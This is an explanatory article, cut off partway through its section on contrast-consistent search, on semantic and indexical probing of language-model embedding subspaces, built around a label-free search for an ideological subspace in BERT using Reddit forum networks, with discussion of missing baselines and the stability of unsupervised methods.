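# How to find out what an embedding subspace encodes: semantic and indexical probing of language-model representations

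## What a subspace is and what it means to interpret one

An embedding subspace is a lower-dimensional part of the numerical space in which a language model represents words. A model's representation of a word mixes many kinds of information, from its grammar to traces of who wrote the sentence. Researchers look for subspaces because a small one may hold mostly one kind of information, and interpreting a subspace means finding out which kind. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2022) proposes two ways to interpret a subspace when nobody knows in advance what it encodes. Semantic probing identifies the word meanings and contrasts the subspace captures. Indexical probing examines how the layout of the subspace reflects structure outside the text, such as political camps.

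### Embeddings, projections and complements

A language model turns each word into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space. Older methods gave each word one fixed vector. Newer models compute a contextualized embedding, a vector for the word as it occurs in a particular sentence, so "boot" has different vectors in "She laced up her left boot" and "She put the case in the boot". In the base version of BERT, the 2018 model that Hofmann and colleagues used, each embedding has 768 numbers.

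Nobody can picture 768 dimensions, but three are enough to show what a subspace is. Suppose a toy model produced these embeddings of "boot" (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | Embedding | Part in the plane | Part in the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She laced up her left boot. | (3, 1, 4) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Did she lace up her left boot? | (3, 1, −2) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |
| She put the case in the boot. | (−2, 5, 4) | (−2, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |

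A subspace is a line, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions that passes through the origin of the space. The subspace in the table is the plane of the first two coordinates. Projecting an embedding onto this plane means moving it to the nearest point in the plane, which here means setting the third coordinate to zero. The orthogonal complement is everything at right angles to the plane, in this case the line along the third coordinate, and it contains the part of the embedding that the projection removes. The projection and the removed part add up to the original embedding.

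In the full space, the two footwear sentences lie 6 units apart, and the first of them lies about 6.4 units from the car sentence. These distances show hardly any grouping by meaning. In the plane, the two footwear sentences coincide, and the car sentence is still about 6.4 units away. The plane therefore encodes the sense of "boot", and the difference between a statement and a question lies in the complement.

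Real subspaces seldom line up with the coordinates like this. A line may run in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. To project (3, 1, 4) onto it, we multiply matching coordinates and add the products: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 4 = 2.6. We then move 2.6 units along the line, to (1.56, 2.08, 0). The remainder, (1.44, −1.08, 4), is at right angles to the line and belongs to its complement.

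*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (Hernandez and Andreas, 2021) found that grammatical information in BERT and in ELMo, a slightly older model, usually lay in slanted subspaces of this sort. Freely oriented subspaces of about ten dimensions or fewer held most of what a classifier needed to identify parts of speech, whereas selecting from the original coordinates required keeping more than half of them. Search methods therefore often rotate the whole space first and then keep a few of the rotated coordinates. The rotation preserves every distance, so information is lost only when coordinates are dropped afterwards.

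### Probes, and subspaces with and without a name

A probe is a test of what one can read from a representation. Often it is a small classifier: the researcher feeds it embeddings, trains it to predict some property of the words, and measures its accuracy on words it has not seen. Hernandez and Andreas used probes to give "encodes" an exact meaning. On their definition, a subspace encodes a property if

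accuracy of the best probe on the full embeddings − accuracy of the best probe on the projected embeddings ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance that the researcher chooses. They set it at 0.05, trained a projection and a probe together for one dimension, then two, and so on, and took the smallest number of dimensions that met the condition. For a set of 45 part-of-speech tags in BERT, that number lay between 4 and 10, depending on the layer (the stage of the model's computation) from which the embeddings came. With arbitrary tags in place of the real ones it lay between 26 and 256. So the small numbers reflect something about how BERT represents grammar, since a probe could not squeeze just any labelling into so little space.

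Good probing accuracy shows that information can be read from a subspace, but not whether the model uses it. Hernandez and Andreas cite earlier studies in which models encoded linguistic information that had no causal link to their performance on a task. Subspace patching can provide evidence of use. As Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) define it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the method takes a model's activation (a vector it computes on the way to its output), replaces the part that lies in a subspace with the corresponding part from another input, and leaves the part in the orthogonal complement unchanged. If patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that is fallible evidence that the model uses the subspace to recall where a landmark is.

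Hernandez and Andreas used labels to search for subspaces, so each subspace they found already had a name. Every word in their corpus was tagged with its part of speech, and they looked for the directions that preserved those tags, so the result was by construction a part-of-speech subspace. Research on gender bias in embeddings has typically worked in a similar way, using word lists such as gender-specific job titles. This is convenient, but it limits the search to properties that somebody has already thought of and has labels for.

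A label-free search starts instead from some regularity in the data. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, start from the observation that many features exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", for example, it cannot also be "a". They illustrate the idea with a three-dimensional space in which one group of three mutually exclusive features forms three arrows pointing different ways in the horizontal plane, and a second group of two lies along the vertical axis. Every data point combines one feature from each group. When the points are projected onto the horizontal plane, they all fall along the three arrows, and each has a close neighbour. If the space is wrongly divided into a vertical plane and the remaining horizontal axis, the points scatter over the whole vertical plane and their nearest neighbours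 are further away. The method therefore looks for the rotation of the space that minimises the distance to the nearest neighbour within each subspace.

This procedure produces a set of subspaces without anyone specifying what the features are, so someone then has to work out what each subspace holds. Hofmann and colleagues had the same difficulty with a subspace they derived from the network of shared users among political forums on Reddit. They named it the ideological subspace after what they were searching for, and used semantic and indexical probing to check what it contained.

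### Two kinds of association

The two probes correspond to two kinds of association, which Hofmann and colleagues illustrate with the word "immigrants". Political language often relies on framing, which means stressing one aspect of an issue so that it seems the important one. In the United States, liberals tend to frame immigrants as victims, while conservatives often frame them as criminals.

Within a text, a frame consists of words that occur together. A writer who frames immigrants as criminals puts "immigrants" near words about crime, which moves the contextualized embedding of "immigrants" towards that of "criminals". This link between words is a semantic association. Conservatives also use this frame more than liberals do, and Hofmann and colleagues call this link between language and the people who use it an indexical association. If this association is strong enough, one could predict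 a writer's politics from the embedding of a single word.

Semantic and indexical differences can occur independently. Suppose both political camps used the "victims" and "criminals" frames equally often. Embeddings of "immigrants" would still spread out between "victims" and "criminals", and a semantic probe would detect that contrast, but an embedding's position would not help predict the writer's politics. Conversely, a British speaker says "nappies" where an American says "diapers", so the choice of word is a good clue to nationality although both words mean the same thing.

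Hofmann and colleagues expected to find both semantic and indexical associations in the ideological subspace. One direction might capture agency, ranging from immigrants who act to immigrants who are acted upon, and liberal and conservative texts might occupy different regions of the same subspace. A researcher who ran only the semantic probe would find the contrast in agency but miss the political grouping. Running only the indexical probe would reveal the grouping, but not which difference in language separated the texts.

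### Where the word "indexical" comes from

The term goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who sorted signs by what connects them to the things they stand for. An icon, such as a portrait, resembles its object. A symbol depends on a convention or general rule, as most words do. An index refers to its object by virtue of "being really affected by that Object" (*Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce*, 1994). A weathercock is an index of the wind's direction because the wind turns it. *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a molehill on a lawn, which is a sign of moles because moles make such mounds, while the colour of the soil hardly matters.

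One of Peirce's examples of an index is close to the later use of the term in linguistics. He sees a man with a rolling gait and takes it as "a probable indication that he is a sailor". Life at sea affects how a man walks, so an observer can infer from the walk that he is a sailor, with some risk of error. A listener can make the same kind of inference from how someone speaks. Peirce also came to recognise that a sign can belong to more than one of his three kinds. The word "nappies" is a symbol because it refers to its object by convention, and it is also an index of where the speaker comes from.

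The linguist Roman Jakobson brought Peirce's idea into the study of grammar, and his student Michael Silverstein made it central to linguistic anthropology. Silverstein uses the term broadly, and in *The dialectics of indexical semiosis* it covers forms that indicate anything from a speaker's lasting demographic traits to a role or a passing attitude. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier article, Silverstein (2003), *Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life*, which uses indexical order to clarify classic examples from sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies across society.

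*Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) describes a case that illustrates indexical order. People on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, had a distinctive way of pronouncing the vowel in words like "right", but over the years they had been adopting the mainland pronunciation. In the early 1960s, the linguist William Labov found that some islanders were reversing this change. They belonged to the fishing community, whose hold on the local economy was under threat from tourism. The island pronunciation had simply marked a speaker as an islander, but now it marked a particular kind of islander, one with a claim to authenticity. The second meaning builds on the first, and Silverstein's "order" refers to this layering. His term is unrelated to the labels "first-order" and "second-order" that Hofmann and colleagues give to semantic and indexical associations.

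Nguyen, Rosseel and Grieve (2021), in *On learning and representing social meaning in NLP*, brought these ideas into natural language processing. They separate referential meaning, which is what an utterance is about, from social meaning, which is what the choice of one form over another conveys about the speaker's background and identity. "Coming" and "comin'" have the same referential meaning, but in the United States the first sounds urban and the second Southern. Social meaning also depends on the situation. In one experiment, listeners found a speaker knowledgeable with the "-ing" pronunciation when the speaker was introduced as a professor, and with "-in'" when the same speaker was introduced as an experienced professional. The findings of an indexical probe therefore apply to the community and period its texts come from, and may not hold elsewhere.

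Nguyen and colleagues also saw a technical obstacle in the way a model usually packs different aspects of meaning into one representation. Finding a subspace for one aspect gets around this. The ideological case stretches the concept somewhat, because sociolinguists mostly compare different ways of saying the same thing, and a writer who calls immigrants criminals is not saying the same thing as one who calls them victims. Here the index is a habit of associating certain words, so the semantic difference itself carries the social information. Hofmann and colleagues also acknowledge that political ideology is not a typical sociolinguistic variable, but they argue for including it because it shapes people's social identity in a similarly crucial way.

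Philosophers of language use "indexical" in a narrower sense than the one in "indexical probing". For them, an indexical is roughly an expression whose reference can shift from one context to another (Braun 2001, *Indexicals*). The standard examples are words such as "I", "you", "here" and "now". The two senses are related. Peirce counted "this" and "that" among his indices because they direct the hearer's attention to the thing meant. In "I left the nappies in the boot", the word "I" is an indexical in the philosophers' sense because it refers to whoever is speaking, but an American could use it just as well. The words "nappies" and "boot" suggest a British speaker, and an indexical probe picks up clues of this kind.

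## Finding a subspace without labels: the Reddit ideology study

Hofmann and colleagues searched for the ideological subspace without political labels, because social media posts seldom carry them and sorting texts into left-wing and right-wing assumes there are exactly two camps. They instead used a record of which discussion forums share users, and looked for a small subspace from which a model could still predict those connections.

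### Shared users as a substitute for labels

Reddit is a discussion site divided into forums called subreddits, such as r/socialism or r/Conservative. One can represent it as a network by linking subreddits that share unusually many users. Such a network may carry political information because of homophily, the tendency of connected people and groups to be alike. Two subreddits that share many users probably have similar politics and frame abortion or immigration in similar ways. But their grammar should have little to do with how close they are in the network. The directions of the embedding space that help predict links should therefore be the ones that carry ideology. In their conference slides, Hofmann and colleagues describe the target as a subspace with "all and only information relevant to framing and ideological bias".

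The texts and networks come from a public dataset, *The Reddit Politosphere* (Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert, 2022). To build it, the researchers trained a simple classifier for each year to distinguish comments in eight openly political subreddits from comments in general-interest ones. Its accuracy was between 81.3% and 84.1%. They counted a subreddit as political if it had at least 1,000 comments and 100 users in a year and the classifier labelled at least two thirds of that year's comments as political. This produced 751 candidates. Hofmann then removed 146 by hand, including forums for political games, which left 605 subreddits for the years 2008 to 2019.

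To build each year's network, they counted the users who had posted at least ten comments in each of a pair of subreddits. Large subreddits share many users by chance, so they kept only the links whose counts clearly exceeded what chance would produce. The ideology study uses the networks from 2013 to 2019, the years with at least 100 subreddits.

There is good evidence that these networks reflect party politics. In the 2019 network, Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert found that Democratic subreddits were on average 2.11 steps from one another but 3.15 steps from randomly chosen subreddits. For Republican subreddits the figures were 1.89 and 3.09. The two parties' subreddits were on average 3.44 steps apart, further than either party's were from random subreddits. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, found something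 similar using subreddit vectors computed only from data on who commented where. They drew a partisan line from r/democrats to r/Conservative, and subreddits' positions along it closely matched the party affiliation given in their descriptions (r = 0.92).

But people also share forums for reasons other than ideology. The dataset's creators write that subreddits with many common users are likely to be "ideologically or topically similar". Of their 605 subreddits, 101 are devoted to a region and 13 to gun control, while 43 openly support the Democrats and 20 the Republicans. *Polarization and echo chambers in Reddit's political discourse* (Cirulli, Desiderio and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the networks for 2013 to 2017 with its own statistical filter. Some of the resulting clusters were ideological, such as a far-left one, but others grouped subreddits about Canada, the United Kingdom and Europe,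 or about geopolitics. Democratic and Conservative subreddits shared a cluster in 2014 and 2015 and clearly separated only in 2016. For those two earlier years, the network therefore provided less basis for the search to separate mainstream Democrats from conservatives than to separate the far left from both.

Users may also visit a forum to argue with its members. *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit* (De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini, 2021) identified supporters of Trump and Clinton around the 2016 election and found that they interacted more across the divide than within their own camps. This does not contradict the clustering of whole forums, because the study looked at interactions between individuals, but it shows that taking part in the same discussion is weak evidence of agreement. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between subreddits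 can produce user overlap. They say they did not find that it affected their results, but warn that the method might work less well on a network with too little homophily.

The search uses no labels marking forums as left-wing or right-wing. But the researchers chose political forums and political terms beforehand, which makes it much more likely that any subspace the search finds will relate to politics.

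### Averaging and rotating the embeddings

The terms came from a procedure that Hofmann, Dong and colleagues (2021) developed for a sister study on the same networks, *Modeling Ideological Salience and Framing in Polarized Online Groups*. For each year, they compared the vocabulary of political subreddits with that of general-interest ones, considering only words and two-word phrases that occur mostly inside noun phrases. They kept the 1,000 terms, such as "abortion" and "social security", that were most informative about whether a comment was political.

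For each term and subreddit, Hofmann and colleagues averaged the term's BERT embeddings across that subreddit's comments. For "abortion" in 2013, this produced a table, X, with 108 rows (one for each subreddit) and 768 columns. Averaging removes much of the accidental variation between sentences. It also hides disagreement within a subreddit, since if users are evenly split between two frames, the average vector falls somewhere between them.

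The model then multiplies X by a matrix R, which rotates the space. A small example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose that forums A and B share users, that C and D share users, and that there are no other links. Their embeddings of some term have two coordinates, and the rotation turns the axes by 45 degrees:

| Forum | Original embedding | First rotated coordinate | Second rotated coordinate |
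|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | −1.41 | 2.83 |
| B | (3, 5) | −1.41 | 5.66 |
| C | (3, 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| D | (5, 3) | 1.41 | 5.66 |

In the original space, A is equally far from C and from its partner B, and neither coordinate separates the two pairs on its own, so the model would have to keep both. After the rotation, the first coordinate separates the pairs perfectly, and the model can drop the second.

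The model learns R during training, and nothing in ordinary training would keep R a pure rotation. It might stretch some directions and flatten others. A penalty discourages this:

Lₒ = ‖RRᵀ − I‖²

Here Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. If R is orthogonal, it preserves all distances and angles, RRᵀ equals I, and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows as RRᵀ gets further from I, so training keeps R close to orthogonal but does not force it to be exactly so.

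### Predicting links and shrinking the space

The model learns which coordinates matter by predicting the links between subreddits. It uses a graph auto-encoder, a type of neural network from Kipf and Welling's *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (2016). The first layer replaces each subreddit's rotated embedding with a weighted sum of that embedding and those of its neighbours in the network. A neighbour v contributes to subreddit u with the weight 1/√(dᵤdᵥ), where d is a subreddit's number of links plus one, so a subreddit with many links has less influence on each neighbour. The layer then multiplies the sum by a weight matrix, which reduces it from 768 numbers to ten, and sets negative values to zero. The second layer takes the same kind of weighted sum of the first layer's outputs and multiplies it by another weight matrix, but keeps negative values.

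Each subreddit now has a vector of ten numbers. To score a pair, the model multiplies matching numbers in the two vectors, adds the products, and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. If it scored pairs in the example above directly from the first rotated coordinate, A and B would get (−1.41) × (−1.41) ≈ 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88. A and C would get −2, which converts to 0.12.

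The prediction loss, Lₚ, is the average of −log p over linked pairs and −log(1 − p) over unlinked pairs. It is small when the model gives high probabilities to linked pairs and low probabilities to unlinked ones.

A third term shrinks the space. The first weight matrix has 768 rows, and row j, written wⱼ, contains the ten weights through which rotated coordinate j enters the network. The sparsity penalty adds up the lengths of these rows:

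Lₛ = Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖

If a row consists entirely of zeros, its coordinate has no influence on the predictions. The penalty uses a row's length, and not the square of its length, because its pull towards zero then stays equally strong however short the row has become. A row that contributes little to the predictions ends up at exactly zero. The full loss is

L = Lₚ + λₒLₒ + λₛLₛ,

where λₒ and λₛ are positive numbers that set the weight of each penalty. The coordinates whose rows survive training define the ideological subspace. To project any other embedding into it, one applies the same rotation and keeps only those coordinates.

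Hofmann and colleagues trained a separate model for each year. They split both the terms and the links into 60% for training, 20% for development (choosing settings) and 20% for the final test, so the test used only terms and links absent from training. They trained each model on one term at a time, using that term's embeddings to predict the training links. All terms shared one rotation and one set of weights, so training favoured directions that help predict links from many terms over those that help only with, say, "abortion".

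### How much the small subspace retains

Hofmann and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen pair without a link. Guessing gives .5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They computed the AUC separately for each test term and took the mean. For comparison, they trained the same graph auto-encoder on the original 768-dimensional embeddings, without the rotation or the sparsity penalty.

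| Year | Subreddits | Links | Dimensions kept | Test AUC, subspace | Test AUC, full space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 108 | 324 | 17 | .699 | .683 |
| 2014 | 132 | 335 | 17 | .735 | .725 |
| 2015 | 168 | 493 | 17 | .660 | .699 |
| 2016 | 255 | 1,318 | 13 | .669 | .683 |
| 2017 | 295 | 1,572 | 6 | .687 | .687 |
| 2018 | 316 | 1,604 | 19 | .695 | .700 |
| 2019 | 412 | 2,536 | 6 | .696 | .707 |
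| Mean | | | | .692 | .698 |

The study chose the number of dimensions using a rule of thumb. As the model keeps more dimensions, the AUC rises steeply and then levels off. An algorithm locates the bend in this curve, known as the knee, and the study uses the number of dimensions at that point. The sizes in the table are a compromise between compactness and accuracy, and a different rule could have given somewhat different sizes.

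Using only the subspace reduces performance very little. Across the seven years, counting development and test data separately, only six of the fourteen differences between the two models were statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that most of what BERT's embeddings encode is irrelevant to framing, since discarding between 97.5% and 99.2% of the dimensions did little harm.

The network's design makes this result less surprising. The first layer reduces every embedding to ten numbers, each a weighted sum of the 768 coordinates, so even the predictions of the model trained on the full space depend on at most ten directions. A suitable rotation would line those directions up with ten coordinates, and deleting the other 758 would then leave every prediction unchanged. Some subspace of at most ten dimensions was therefore bound to match the full space, whatever BERT's embeddings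 contained. The experiment shows that training can find such a subspace, and that six dimensions came close in 2017 and 2019. The same limit prevents the network from using every direction in the larger subspaces. Of the 19 dimensions kept for 2018, at least nine have no effect on the predicted links.

An AUC of about .69 is also modest, although the task is hard because the model predicts links from the embeddings of one term at a time. In the sister study, Hofmann, Dong and colleagues reached a mean AUC of .912 when they combined up to 150 terms and used both how often each subreddit mentioned a term and how it framed the term morally.

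The paper takes the similar sizes of the seven subspaces as a sign that they may encode similar information. This is weak evidence, because each year's model learned its own rotation and two subspaces of equal size can point in entirely different directions. The sizes also vary by a factor of three.

### The missing comparison with meaningless features

Comparing the subspace with the full space measures how much performance drops when the model uses only the subspace, but not how much the embeddings contributed in the first place. The graph auto-encoder also receives the network's links as input, and it can use known links to predict others. If two subreddits both share users with the same five forums, they probably share users with each other, and this can be predicted without any text. Hofmann and colleagues report no run in which random or shuffled vectors replaced the embeddings, so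 the AUC from the network alone is unknown.

Results on other networks suggest that it could have been substantial. Kipf and Welling tested their graph auto-encoder on three citation networks, where nodes are papers and links are citations, with and without information about the papers' content:

| Network | AUC without content | AUC with content |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | .843 | .910 |
| Citeseer | .787 | .895 |
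| Pubmed | .822 | .964 |

Content helped in all three cases, but most of the improvement over guessing came from the links. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Reddit, since some networks are more predictable than others, but they show that a graph auto-encoder can score well above .69 without any text.

Lapenna and De Bacco (2025), in *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?*, found that content mattered even less. They gave several graph neural networks either real information about each node or a list of the node's known links. On the seven networks that came with real information, the two versions generally performed about equally well, except on a small biological network, where the list of links did much better.

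There is a mathematical reason why even random vectors can work. Qarkaxhija, Wegner and Scholtes (2024), in *Link Prediction with Untrained Message Passing Layers*, removed the trainable weights from graph networks, so that only the mixing of neighbours remained. They assumed that the nodes' starting vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Let S be the matrix of mixing weights and l the number of layers. The score for nodes u and v, before its conversion into a probability, is then the entry for u and v in

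Sˡ(Sˡ)ᵀ.

This number is a weighted count of the paths of length 2l between the two nodes, including shorter ones because each node also counts as its own neighbour. Each starting vector in effect identifies its node. After mixing, each node's vector contains parts of its neighbours' starting vectors, so two nodes with many neighbours in common have similar vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions work well as identifiers because they are almost at right angles to one another. The Reddit study's 768 dimensions were ample for its 412 or fewer subreddits.

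The theory fits the Reddit model only loosely. Embeddings of the same term in different subreddits are likely to be similar, so they identify subreddits less well than random vectors would, and the trained weights reduce them to ten dimensions. When Hofmann, Dong and colleagues used ordinary layers instead of layers that combine information from neighbours, the mean AUC fell from .912 to .749. On these networks, text alone therefore predicted links fairly well, but the model did much better when it could also use the graph.

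In the ideology study, the embeddings had some effect on link prediction. Among 600 terms from 2016, those whose embeddings were more spread out in the subspace gave better predictions, and spread accounted for about a third of the variation in AUC (R² = .344). For example, the embeddings of "lgbt" were widely scattered, with left-wing and right-wing subreddits at opposite ends, while those of "private server" formed a tight clump. Since the network was the same for every term, the differences in AUC must come from the embeddings. But embeddings that are further apart also make individual subreddits easier to identify, so we would expect this correlation whether or not the spread reflects ideology.

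Randomly reassigning each subreddit's embeddings to another subreddit and retraining the model would help decide between these explanations. The network and the spread of the vectors would stay the same, but the language would no longer match the subreddit's place in the network. Any fall in AUC would measure how much that match contributes. Until someone runs this test, the link-prediction scores offer only weak support for calling the subspace ideological, and the evidence comes mainly from the two probes. In the indexical probe, for example, a classifier distinguished a left-wing from a right-wing subreddit more accurately in the subspace than in the full space from 2013 to 2016.

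### Later uses of the method

Hofmann and colleagues expected their method to work on other homophilous networks with text attached to each node. They suggested using friendship networks to study gender bias and citation networks to study differences between scientific fields. On a platform such as Twitter, where each node is one person, researchers might first have to group users to get enough text per node. They acknowledged that a supervised method might be preferable where good word lists or labels already exist.

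No published study appears to have repeated the search on a newer language model or applied it to any of these networks. Cirulli and colleagues reused the Reddit data but did not look for an embedding subspace. The figures in this section therefore describe BERT as of 2022.

The closest later work on political leanings trains its probes on labelled examples. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports probes on the attention heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the components that pass information between words. The best probe identified political leaning with an accuracy of .90. Altering the output of 256 heads shifted the model's English answers towards a chosen ideology. This is evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect, which the Reddit study does not provide. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) also studies how to locate and steer a partisan direction inside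 a large language model.

Later label-free searches have used other signals and studied other subjects. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extracted a gender direction from language models without labelled data and used it to reduce gender bias in the models' predictions. They found the approach also worked for racial bias.

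## What a search without labels leaves undetermined

Before naming a subspace like the one from Reddit, a researcher needs to know how much of the result the search objective determined. The axes inside the subspace may be arbitrary. A second run with a different random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values, may produce a different subspace. The objective may also reward something other than what the researcher was looking for.

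### Why a single coordinate may mean nothing

Many objectives determine the span of a subspace, meaning all the points one can reach by combining its axes, but not the axes themselves. Suppose two runs find the same plane, and four texts about immigrants have these positions in it (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Immigrants act | Text is hostile | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
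| B | no | yes | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| C | yes | yes | (5, 5) | (7, 1) |
| D | no | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The axes of run 2 are the axes of run 1 rotated by about 37 degrees. All distances are the same in both runs (A and B, for example, are about 7.1 units apart), so an objective that depends only on distances gives both runs the same score. An objective that passes the coordinates to a network also gives both the same score if the network's weights can undo the rotation.

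In run 1, the first coordinate shows whether immigrants act and the second whether the text is hostile. In run 2, each coordinate mixes the two. A researcher who looked at the first coordinate in run 2 would find text C at one end and text D at the other, and might call the coordinate "threat", a plausible label that reflects only the angle at which the run happened to stop. The same problem affects neighbor distance minimization, Huang and Hahn's search for mutually exclusive features, because rotating the axes within one of its subspaces leaves the distances there unchanged.

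The Reddit model is a less clear case. If we rotate its kept coordinates among themselves and rotate the first weight matrix to compensate, the predictions and the orthogonality penalty stay the same, but the sparsity penalty, Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖, usually changes. This penalty is smallest, over all such rotations, when the rows wⱼ are at right angles to one another. A model trained to the minimum would therefore have definite axes, except where two rows are equally long. But each row has only ten entries, so at most ten non-zero rows can be at right angles, and in five of the seven years Hofmann and colleagues kept between 13 and 19 coordinates. Those models had not reached the minimum, so their axes are partly arbitrary. Even at the minimum, the axes would depend on the geometry of the weights, which need not match any distinction a person would draw.

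It is safer to interpret quantities that no rotation can change, such as the length of a projection, the distance between two embeddings, or the accuracy of a linear classifier that receives all the coordinates. Both probes that Hofmann and colleagues used rely on such quantities.

### Comparing runs with principal angles

Runs 1 and 2 above found the same plane, but comparing them axis by axis would make them look different. Principal angles avoid this problem. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

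To compute them, put unit-length axes at right angles to one another into the columns of a matrix A for one subspace and B for the other. The singular values of AᵀB, which standard software returns, are the cosines of the principal angles. Take a plane with the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another with the axes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

AᵀB = [1, 0; 0, 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0 and about 53 degrees. The planes share one direction completely and agree only partly on the other. For runs 1 and 2, the matrix is [0.8, −0.6; 0.6, 0.8]. Both of its singular values are 1, so both angles are zero.

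The average squared cosine summarizes the overlap in a single number. It is 1 for identical subspaces and (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68 for the two planes. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, its expected value is k/d. With 17 dimensions out of 768 this is about 0.02, so even moderate overlap would be far above chance. That baseline is somewhat too lenient, because BERT's embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, and two searches may overlap simply because both tend to pick out the directions with the most variation. Repeating the search on shuffled data gives a fairer baseline.

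The embeddings for every year in the Reddit study come from the same pretrained BERT, so one could use principal angles to test directly whether the subspaces of different years agree. But this would first require several runs per year, because if two runs on the 2016 data differ as much as a 2016 run and a 2019 run, the difference between the years is not evidence of political change.

### How stable label-free methods are

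The best evidence on the effect of random seeds comes from sparse autoencoders, a popular label-free method. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents, and reconstructs each activation of a language model as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, based on two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used larger dictionaries and a newer design, and found that runs with different seeds often learned different features. Their runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They paired each feature in one run with a feature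 in the other and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that write it back. Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

The unshared features still looked interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted well where the feature was active. Its closest match in the other run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A convincing description of a feature therefore does not show that a second run would produce the same feature.

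Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to study features that don't reappear across runs. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features mattered less for reconstruction and more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An older autoencoder design had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

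The unstable features seldom reappeared individually, but the subspace they spanned in one run closely approximated the subspace they spanned in others. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to rotation. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in the same plane. Separate runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that rotation can produce such instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. The unstable subspaces in GPT-2 are also large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the full space, and subspaces of that size overlap considerably by chance.

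What the search finds also depends on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With one common design, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. So two runs of the Reddit method with nearly equal link-prediction scores may have found different subspaces.

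### The dispute over contrast-consistent search

Even a perfectly reproducible subspace may encode something other than what the researcher was looking for. The best-documented example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS was meant to find the knowledge represented in a model, as distinct from what the model outputs, without using labels for which answers are true.

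CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The researcher records the model's activations for both, x⁺ and x⁻, and subtracts the average of all "Yes" texts from the first and of all "No" texts from the second, so that the final word is no longer the obvious difference. A linear probe p then converts each activation into a probability. Training minimises the average over all questions of

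[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. Across six models and ten datasets, Burns and colleagues reported that CCS was 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. CCS was also half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and it stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to answer incorrectly.

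They argued that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the objective does not single out truth. Any yes/no property h of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can achieve the lowest possible loss, which is zero. If h = 1 for yes and 0 for no, then setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h gives zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero.

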